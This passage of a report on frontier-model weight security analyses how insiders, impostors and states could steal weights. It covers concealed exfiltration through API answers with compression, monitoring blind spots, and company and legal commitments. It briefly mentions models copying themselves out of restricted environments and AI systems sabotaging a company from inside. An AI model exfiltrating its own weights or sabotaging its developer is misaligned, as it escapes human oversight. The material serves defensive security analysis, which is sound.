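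How much a thief can shrink the file also depends on how many bits it uses per number to begin with. Going from 16 bits to one is a sixteenfold reduction, but going from 4 bits to one is only fourfold. If the terabyte in the table were already a 4-bit file, the thief would need 2.3 days at 10 megabits per second instead of 14 hours.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take from a server that answers the public's requests. They assume that the intruder has already taken over the server and can read the weights, but can't carry out a disk. The company limits outgoing traffic to what its users need and checks that it looks normal, so the intruder has to hide the weights in answers to fake accounts. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. At most, the intruder controls 200,000 accounts, a tenth of each answer is hidden data, and the file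 shrinks by a factor of 32. Their formula then gives these times:

| What an average user receives each day | Full-size file | Shrunk 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

The second row fits the study's conclusion that compression could cut the time from months to days. All of these times are optimistic for the thief. The study's small model lost about eight points on the test when compressed 28-fold, so a 32-fold copy would probably be noticeably worse than the original.

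The study assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day. In the text-and-image case, the thief would then succeed 89% of the time without compression and over 99% with it. If the company had a 5% chance of catching the thief each day, the thief's success rate would fall to 0.2% without compression but only to 83% with it. Compression therefore helps the thief most when the company is fairly good at detection. The study doesn't account for a busier thief being easier to catch, which seems likely with 200,000 fake accounts.

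A strict cap on total output is also hard to apply to a popular model. The study assumes 100 million daily users. If each received ten pages of text a day, the service would send out as much data as the model contains every 29 hours. A site limited to 5% of the model's size per year could serve only about 16,000 of those users, or several times as many if it compressed the text. A strict limit is much more practical for an unreleased model that only employees use. For public services, Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images and speech, so that the language model's servers need to send out only text.

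They also tested three changes to the weights themselves:

- Making the weights harder to compress. Extra training increased the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%.
- Changing the weights regularly. The company can keep rearranging the numbers without affecting the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a way around this for one layer, but recovering a whole model looked much harder.
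- Adding a watermark. They hid a record of time and place in one layer, which took a tenth of a second, and could still read it after ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

Brown and colleagues prefer the watermark because it is cheap and effective. It can help a company trace a leak, and Mistral's chief executive said that his company's leaked model had one. But a watermark doesn't prevent theft, and the company can read it only if it obtains the stolen file, which is unlikely if a state steals the model and keeps it to itself.

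### Releasing the key only to approved code

As the CircleCI theft showed, ordinary encryption doesn't protect what a running program holds in memory. Confidential computing is meant to protect that data. The processor runs the program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read this area, and neither can system administrators.

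A company can load model weights onto a server in encrypted form. In a step called attestation, the server's chips send a key service a record of the software they started with, signed with a key that the manufacturer built in. The service compares the record with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the decryption key to a protected area, where the chips decrypt the weights, run the model and return only the answer.

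The key therefore goes only to approved code on a genuine chip, and no employee's account can receive it, whatever its permissions. RAND specifies that the approved code must not be able to output the weights or the key, since a program that printed the weights would still pass attestation if someone had approved it.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, though RAND judged in 2024 that it wasn't ready for production. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes projects by Microsoft with OpenAI, and by Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into use. It also notes that chips from different makers still lack a common standard for attestation. Current efforts focus on answering users' requests, but employees tend to need the most access for training and research.

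The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues identifies further gaps in current AI chips:

- NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. The draft wants the AI chip to block the rest of the server by itself, even if an attacker controls that server.
- Manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks on the chip.
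- Current systems don't prevent the composition attacks mentioned earlier. The draft suggests allowing operations only in an approved order, or merging them into larger programs that developers have checked as a whole.

Chip designers have to add most of these features before manufacturing begins, so a company that wants them has to ask its supplier years ahead.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that even with confidential computing, an AI chip's main memory holds the weights unencrypted. The hardware restricts who can read that memory, but someone who physically taps it could bypass this restriction. Jain and colleagues also say that confidential computing slows responses by roughly 10% to 20%, and that most models run without it. Their own software, CloakLM, scrambles the arrangement of the weights in memory so a raw copy is jumbled. They designed it to hinder outsiders,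 such as another customer of the same cloud provider, and acknowledge that it doesn't protect against someone who controls the machine running the model, because that person can find out how the weights are arranged. It would therefore do little against an administrator, or an impostor using an administrator's account.

A more ambitious option is a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside. It would be the closest equivalent to a security key. Gekker and colleagues think a complete version is probably several years from production. Besides the engineering work, they point to a gap in research. Cryptographers spent decades proving that devices can safely use the secret keys they hold, but there is no comparable body of work on how much a model's answers reveal about its weights.

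### Weight enclaves

The SL5 draft combines several of these controls in what it calls a weight enclave. The company would build a network with no outside connection. Enclaves inside this network would hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, including those for training and interpretability. Each enclave would be in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data could leave.

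The draft bans interactive coding, so an impostor with a researcher's live session couldn't explore the enclave by trial and error. An insider would have to get malicious code through testing first, and would leave a copy of it for investigators.

The output limit would cap losses even if an attacker got past everything else, as long as the model is much larger than the results people need. The draft suggests shrinking those results further by summarizing data inside the enclave and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. It doesn't give a number for the limit.

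Larger transfers would have to be made by moving encrypted disks. This would make it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. The draft, a first version meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, lists this as an open question.

### Impostors, insiders and administrators

An impostor using a researcher's account faces nearly the same limits as an insider using it, but an enclave administrator may be able to change those limits.

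| Measure | Impostor with a researcher's account | Insider with that account | Administrator of the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Can use the model but not read the file | Same | Could replace the functions |
| Output limit in software | Slows the theft | Slows the theft | Could raise the limit |
| Output limit in hardware | Slows the theft | Slows the theft | Slows copying over the network, but not a drive carried out |
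| Closed room | Has to turn up in person | Can take only notes and memories, if searches work | Same, if guards search administrators too |
| Confidential computing | Account can't obtain the key | Same | Can't read protected memory, but could approve unsafe code or attack the chip |
| Signed code only | Can't run new code | Has to get it through testing | Could sign it, if one person holds the signing key |

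Confidential computing does the most to restrict an administrator, because it is designed for servers whose operator may be dishonest. But it shifts trust to whoever maintains the list of approved code and sets the rules for releasing keys. If the same administrator does both, it provides little protection. The company should give those jobs to different people and require two people to approve changes.

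An administrator may also have physical access to the machines. Encryption helps protect against this, and SL4 requires enough guards and electronic checks that no two people can reach the machines without someone else's approval.

These measures protect only the copies they cover, so a thief could bypass the enclave by stealing an old backup from an ordinary server or a copy from a customer's site.

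### Don't researchers need freer access?

The main objection is that researchers investigating a strange result may not know what to measure until they have looked at the model, and a list of approved functions can't cover questions nobody has thought of yet. RAND reports that its experts debated output limits heatedly. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

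RAND argues that researchers can have flexibility without being able to take the weights away. They can run any code if little data comes out, or see any amount of data if they can't leave with it. RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second. A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, almost nine times that rate, would let one researcher read results but not move large files.

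Suppose an interpretability researcher records 16,000 numbers from inside a model for each token it processes, at two bytes per number. A million tokens would produce 32 gigabytes, which would take 32 months to export under RAND's suggested quota of one gigabyte a month. If she analyzes the recordings on the protected server instead, she may need to export only a chart and a page of results, but she can't use her own machine or share the raw data with colleagues elsewhere.

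This reply is convincing for planned experiments, but less so for repairing a training run that has just failed. An engineer may need to try twenty things in an hour. RAND's closed room would allow that, although RAND says it is expensive and hard to scale. Under the SL5 draft, the engineer could work that quickly only on less sensitive models outside the enclave, and some faults appear only in the largest model.

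Neither RAND nor the draft measures how much research time a company would lose to these restrictions. A company could find out by moving one team to a restricted server for a few months and recording which tasks the team couldn't do there. It could then build approved tools for the common tasks and use the closed room only for the rest.

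## Can monitoring and vetting catch a valid user in time?

Monitoring can catch a valid user who does something that legitimate work never requires, such as sending a weight file to an outside address. It is much worse at detecting a careful insider whose theft resembles ordinary research. Vetting is meant to keep such people away from the weights, but a private company has few ways to find out whether a state has recruited someone. Both work better when few people have access, because the company can then investigate each warning properly.

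### What a company can log

A company can record almost every step on the way to the weights, though each record has gaps.

| Record | What might stand out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of weight files | An account opening a model its team doesn't use | A thief whose job involves that model |
| Releases of decryption keys | A key going to an unfamiliar machine | Copying after decryption |
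| Code that loads weights | A new job that writes them somewhere else | Code that looks harmless |
| Approvals and permissions | A new approver added just before a request | An approval that a colleague gave as a favor |
| Outgoing traffic | A large or steady flow to a new address | A drive carried out of the building |
| Doors and server racks | A visit with no repair scheduled | A real repair with a second purpose |
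| Questions to internal AI tools | Searches unrelated to the employee's work | Questions asked elsewhere |

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists insider access among the ways to steal a deployed model and argues that companies should match each kind of attack with the records that would reveal it. The last row of the table is a fairly new kind of record, logs of what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends keeping these logs because a model can produce sensitive information that isn't in any file. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI had used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to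 Saudi Arabia.

Logs are useful only if they are preserved. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intruders who clear logs and disguise their changes to files. It advises companies to send logs to a central store immediately and to raise an alert if a log unexpectedly stops. It also criticizes the common practice of deleting logs after 90 days. Intrusions in the espionage campaign described earlier went undiscovered for an average of 393 days, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would typically have lost the record of the break-in about ten months before discovering it.

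### How software decides what is unusual

The simplest detector is a fixed rule. If nobody has a legitimate reason to send more than a gigabyte from the weight store to an outside address, one such transfer should trigger an alert, whoever is responsible. But many actions are normal for one person and odd for another. Behavioral detection therefore compares people with a baseline, which is a record of what they and their colleagues usually do. A basic version works like this:

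1. Count. Each day, the software counts a few things for each account, such as gigabytes read, machines contacted and hours active.
2. Compare. It calculates the account's average over the past few months and how much the count normally varies. It may do the same for people in similar jobs.
3. Score. The further today's count is from the average, relative to the normal variation, the higher the score.
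4. Alert. If the score passes a threshold, an analyst investigates.

Suppose a product engineer reads 20 gigabytes on an average day, with a standard deviation (a measure of normal variation) of 10 gigabytes. If an impostor uses her account to read a 1.5-terabyte model, that day's total will be almost 150 standard deviations above her average. Suppose instead that the thief is an engineer who maintains the models. He reads 2 terabytes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1.5 terabytes. Reading one extra model puts him one standard deviation above his average, and he reads at least that much on about one ordinary day in six.

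The second engineer is the one with access to the weights. He also knows when the company plans to copy a model to a new data center, and can steal it then. If he has more time, he can gradually raise the amount of reading that monitoring software treats as normal for him. Reading 2% more each week doubles his weekly total in 35 weeks, and software that keeps updating his average may never flag a day as unusual. Linwei Ding spread his uploads from Google over most of a year.

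Monitoring outbound transfers more closely than reads makes sense because few jobs require moving a model outside the organization. AI agents need separate baselines for normal activity because an agent may read more in an hour than its owner reads in a month.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when thieves are rare. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 users for 250 working days a year, or 250,000 user-days. If the software raises a false alarm on 0.1% of those user-days, analysts get 250 false alerts a year. If one user is a thief who is active on ten days, and the software flags half of those days, analysts also get five real alerts, about 2% of the total.

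With 50 users, there are 12,500 user-days and about 12.5 false alerts. The same thief still adds five, so about 29% are real.

| Case | False alerts a year | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| 50 users | 12.5 | 5 | 29% |
| 1,000 users, a tenth as many false alarms | 25 | 5 | 17% |
| 50 users, thief flagged on one day in ten | 12.5 | 1 | 7% |

The jump from 2% to 29% depends on there being exactly one thief in either group. If every user had the same small chance of being a thief, the smaller group would have fewer thieves and fewer false alarms, and the share of alerts that are real would be the same in both. Assuming one thief is reasonable for a state that will recruit somebody from whoever has access, but less reasonable for employees who decide to steal on their own.

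With the smaller group, analysts get about one false alert a month instead of one every working day. At four hours each, false alerts take up 50 hours a year instead of 1,000. With so few, analysts can also act before they are sure. If the software pauses a suspicious transfer until somebody has checked it, one needless pause a month is a minor nuisance. Without a pause, an alert may arrive after the thief has the file, unless limits on outgoing data have slowed the transfer.

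### How long do intruders go unnoticed?

Most intruders have had plenty of time to copy data before they were discovered. Mandiant found that the intrusions it investigated in 2025 had lasted a median of 14 days before discovery, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers. In 14 days, a 10-megabit-per-second connection could carry about 1.5 terabytes, nearly all of Kimi K3's weights. Over 122 days, 1.2 megabits per second would be enough.

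In 52% of the investigations, the victim found the first evidence of the intrusion, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did so in the other 14%, usually to demand money. The median time to detection was nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them. An outsider is unlikely to alert an AI company that a spy has stolen from it.

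These medians are probably too low for spies, because they exclude intrusions that were never found. They may be too high for a weight store, because they cover whole corporate networks and a company can watch a few servers much more closely.

*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen et al., 2012), from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, examined 80 cases of fraud in the US financial sector, most of them by insiders. The frauds lasted an average of 32 months before the victims detected them, and the insiders had typically worked for their employer for more than five years before they began. Most cases came to light through audits, customers' complaints or colleagues' suspicions. Someone stealing model weights has an advantage over these fraudsters because they need to copy the model only once, and the original stays in place, so customers have no loss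 to report.

CERT found that many thieves of intellectual property act within 30 days of leaving their jobs, which lets a company narrow the search. If 150 of the 1,000 users leave in a year and the company reviews about 21 working days of logs for each, it checks only 3,150 user-days. At the same false-alarm rate, that produces about three false alerts. A thief who leaves and does all the stealing in that period still adds five true alerts, so about 61% of all alerts are true. But this approach doesn't catch an insider who stays in the job, as a state might want its insider to do.

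### Tests on invented employees

Researchers can rarely test detectors on real insiders, because companies don't like to publish their employees' activity and few have logs of a confirmed thief. Many studies therefore use CERT's synthetic data, which simulates the logins, emails, web visits and file copying of an invented company.

In *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017), Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues used a dataset with 4,000 users, 135 million events and five malicious insiders. Their best model ranked the insiders' malicious activity, on average, as more unusual than about 95.5% of all activity. In a company of 4,000 people, roughly 180 would rank at least as high on a typical day.

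Synthetic data can also make a detector look better than it is. Another popular version of the CERT data has 70 malicious users among 1,000. In the example above, 70 thieves would add 350 real alerts to the 250 false ones, so 58% of alerts would be real instead of 2%, with the same software. The simulated employees also follow programmed habits, and the simulated thieves follow scripts. A detector may learn to recognize those scripts, which real thieves don't follow.

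*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, describes a test closer to real conditions. It used records of about 5,500 employees at a large company, into which a separate team secretly inserted simulated thefts. At best, the 50 most suspicious user-days contained 65 times as many of these thefts as a random sample would. In the example with 1,000 users, where ten of 250,000 user-days involve theft, a list 65 times better than chance would still contain only about one theft per 385 user-days. This comparison is rough because the result might differ with fewer thefts, but it suggests that software can shorten the list analysts review and that analysts are still needed.

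None of these tests used logs from an AI company, where reading a terabyte may be routine. A company could run its own test by asking a few trusted employees to attempt a harmless theft and measuring how long the security team takes to notice.

### What an insider-threat program does

An insider-threat program combines technical alerts with what managers and colleagues know about a person. If an alert shows that an engineer has read a model he doesn't normally work on, he may have changed projects, but the alert deserves more attention if he has also just resigned after a dispute.

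The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adopts NIST's guidance on insider threat programs. Under that guidance, a senior official runs the program, which monitors computers, trains staff and assesses its own performance, and a team from several departments handles incidents. NIST says there is compelling evidence that ongoing disgruntlement and conflicts with coworkers often precede some kinds of insider crime. The draft adds that the program should include information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security, and that warning signs should lead to protective steps such as suspending access.

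The draft also assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government security clearances.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement; consent to monitoring |
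| SenL-2 | Similar monitoring | Same |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks and closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Report travel; follow the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Interviews; checks repeated every 13 months; intensive monitoring | Custodian rules; restrictions after leaving |

The draft's 13-month interval between checks on custodians is longer than the six months in RAND's SL3, which should be a lower standard. The draft partly compensates by requiring new checks whenever monitoring detects a warning sign.

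### Can a private company find a state's recruit?

Thiergart and colleagues leave this question open but are doubtful. They call the five levels the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but say private vetting is "inherently limited" against the states SL5 is meant to stop. A company can interview references and search court records, but it generally can't see what an intelligence agency knows about a foreign recruiter. A state that prepares someone in advance will also make sure that person's record is clean.

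The draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. The SL5 Task Force's later *Personnel Screening* says a company could either partner with the government, which would provide the strongest assurance, or use the five levels on its own. In June 2026, a US presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies. Just Security notes that the memorandum lists help with vetting among the options.

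Government clearance isn't reliable either. Edward Snowden and Harold Martin both held clearances when they took classified files. Vetting can lower the chance that someone with access is a thief, but it doesn't justify relaxing the limits on what that person can copy.

### OpenAI's insider-risk team

OpenAI had a team dedicated to stopping leaks of its technology, including model weights. In 2025 it laid off some of the team's members, according to *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, Zafar's summary of a report by The Information. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed them because it faced a wider range of threats as it grew. Zafar doesn't say how many people left or who took over their work.

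In July 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had recently introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and enhanced vetting of staff, which is evidence that it was not giving up on insider threats. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI was reorganizing its security, but neither shows whether it got better at catching insiders.

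### Privacy and the right to see a report

Employees may reasonably object to an employer that studies their finances, friendships and moods, and the law in some places protects them. A California employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. In Senate testimony cited by Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because no one should show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. The SL5 draft lists monitoring in California and Illinois as an open problem.

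Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state rules for a small set of AI jobs. Either change would make vetting easier, but an employee who lost access because of a mistaken report might never find out what was in it, so some form of independent appeal seems necessary.

Monitoring is easier to limit. A company can closely watch the weight store and the few dozen accounts with access to it, without reading everyone's messages. Judging by the base-rate calculation, this narrower approach also seems to work better.

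### Nationality

Governments worried about Chinese espionage may want to exclude foreign staff. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the restriction on June 30.

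Just Security argues that a ban would damage the companies it was meant to protect. It cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A ban would also fail to exclude people like Snowden and Martin, who are American, and North Korean workers who use Americans' identities.

Just Security proposes vetting people by their access and conduct. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Those who test unreleased models would face questions about regular travel to certain countries, contact with those countries' officials or citizens, and financial ties. The few who could move raw weights would get a review like the one for a security clearance.

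This is fairer than a ban, but it can still penalize people partly for their nationality. A researcher from China who phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese citizens, and an American colleague usually doesn't. Instead of counting that contact against her, reviewers should ask whether somebody could use it to pressure her. US export rules also leave companies less freedom than this proposal implies, because some work requires a license for each Chinese employee, and the government normally denies one if the work involves military technology.

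### Dissent

A program that looks for disgruntled employees may flag people who merely disagree with management. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. The three feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and nobody has said that an insider-threat program was involved.

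Discouraging criticism also harms security, although companies need to enforce rules on confidential information and an employee can use a good cause as cover for a leak. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI employees had been warning the company's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work, including the weights, elsewhere under strict controls. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of the sources.

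A detection program might have flagged the employees who gave those warnings as disgruntled. A company can reduce this risk by investigating employees only for actions such as unusual copying, never for criticism alone. It can also state in advance what staff may tell outside evaluators, and have someone outside the management chain review any decision to suspend a critic's access.

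## Which attackers do companies and regulators promise to stop?

AI developers mostly promise to protect their weights from criminals and other outsiders without a state's resources. Their promises about employees are weaker. Anthropic explicitly excludes any employee who can get access to the systems that process weights, along with anyone a state has recruited. European and Californian rules mention insiders, but neither sets a level of security that a company must reach.

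### Five companies' commitments

Companies make these promises in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Each company names the dangerous abilities it tests for and the protections it will give a model that has them. The strength of security therefore depends on what the model can do, not on what it cost to train.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic promises to keep a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not to the smaller Haiku 4.5.

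OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets requirements by capability. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was by then rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit Californian and European requirements.

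Google DeepMind updated Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a new standard, "Security Level 2+", for models that people could misuse. The standard starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes both state and non-state actors in its misuse scenarios, but that isn't a promise to stop them from stealing a model. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI aimed in its 2025 framework to stop theft by a motivated non-state actor. A new version has been in effect since June 30 (xAI, 2026).

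Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign.

| Company | Attackers covered | Authorized insiders and state recruits | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers | Leaves out staff who can get access to systems that process weights, and state recruits | Models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons |
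| OpenAI | Thresholds depend on the model's abilities, not the attacker | Signed the EU code, which has insider measures | High capability, before deployment; Critical, during development |
| Google DeepMind | Well-resourced non-state attackers | Added insiders in April 2026, but not state attackers | Models that reach a misuse threshold |
| Meta | 2026 misuse scenarios include states; 2025 promise on theft named no class of attacker | Did not sign the EU code | Severe chemical, biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks |
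| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers, in the 2025 version | Signed the EU code's security chapter | Frontier models such as Grok |

Security levels with similar names cover different attackers. RAND's SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders with significant access. Anthropic's ASL-3 covers the syndicates but not those insiders, so it falls short of SL3. As written, Google's Level 2+ covers both groups, although its name suggests a weaker standard. Neither company's level name indicates how well its controls work.

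### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic set out the standard most fully in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025. The company aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". To meet the standard, it had to analyze the threats, set up suitable controls, plan independent audits and tests, and document how outside hosts of its models would comply. It expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees in security or related work. If it couldn't meet the standard or find an adequate temporary substitute, it would delete the weights.

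The standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, "internal employees" and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, including by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

A footnote removed most of the protection that "internal employees" seems to promise. Anthropic said it would mitigate "basic" insider risk but not "sophisticated" insider risk, and it defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The term refers to access rather than skill, so even a junior researcher who can file an access request counts as sophisticated. ASL-3 therefore covers only insiders who would first have to get hold of someone else's access.

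Until May 14, 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days after making it, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. He also pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how large the change was, because Anthropic hadn't said how many employees could get this kind of access.

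Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, it mainly worried that many people would get a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. It considered the number of employees who might be capable of theft too small to affect the risk much. For automated AI research, it worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing weights.

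The first argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the model or sells it to one buyer, but weaker if the thief publishes the weights. LLaMA reached the public after a single leak. An insider who did the same with a frontier model would create the situation Anthropic feared, and its developer could not undo the release the way it can patch a jailbreak.

Despite the exclusion, Anthropic's two-person approval rule does hinder insiders. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic also listed an insider-threat program, fake weights as decoys and simulated insider attacks. But it doesn't claim that such measures would stop an employee with access.

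Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, some of which compete with it. The published definitions don't make clear whether a technician at one of these companies who tried to steal the weights would count as a corporate spy, whom ASL-3 covers, or as an insider with access, whom it doesn't.

### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0. Under version 2.2, models able to dramatically accelerate AI development would have needed at least an "ASL-4" security standard, which would protect against state-level thieves. In the current version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

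Anthropic's strongest protections are now recommendations for AI developers, which it says it can't commit to following unilaterally. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic thinks developers should have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. They should also be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, couldn't do much to bring about a catastrophe.

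Anthropic's own plans for that stage include ambitious research projects on security and an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behavior, including by human insiders. For models that could help experts design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 to the industry but promises a lower minimum itself, with protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

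Anthropic presents this as a collective-action problem. If one careful developer stops to build defenses while others carry on, the least careful ones determine how fast development moves. The argument partly holds for weight theft, since a state that can't steal from the best-protected company can try another. But a stolen copy of the strongest model does more damage than a copy of a weaker one, so the leader's security matters even if its rivals neglect theirs.

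The policy partly allows for this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise that applies if all its relevant competitors have strong protections. Neither promise applies if some competitors are close behind and lack strong protections, which seems the most likely situation.

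Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more favorable. It says the new public roadmap and regular risk reports are useful for transparency but rely largely on self-reporting.

### European law

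Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate". By default, the systemic-risk category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

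Companies can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, each signatory sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it means to stop. These must include outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The code doesn't require every company to be able to stop a state.

The code lists specific measures against insiders. Signatories carry out background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, read or write access to unreleased weights. They also train staff to recognize and report insider threats. The code treats the model as a possible insider too, so companies have to run models in restricted environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

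These measures apply to the insiders ASL-3 leaves out. Anthropic can follow both because the code calls for precautions against these insiders, while the ASL-3 definition describes which attackers Anthropic expects to stop.

The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense because a thief could download the better model instead, but older closed models lose the code's protection as open ones improve.

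### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties", which includes insiders.

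SB 53 doesn't say how good that security must be. A company that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so it has a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the duty covers.

The document that legally binds a company may not be the one the public discusses. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and says it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) similarly says that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and that its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework.

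The reporting rule has a larger gap. Companies must tell the state about "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days, but according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury." A developer could discover that a spy had copied a frontier model without triggering that part of the definition. The European code is stricter. It treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory should report within five days.

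### Federal measures

US federal action in 2026 has mostly addressed weight security indirectly. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release (Burg, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*). The center examines what a model can do and supports research on AI security, but the agreements don't set a standard for storing weights.

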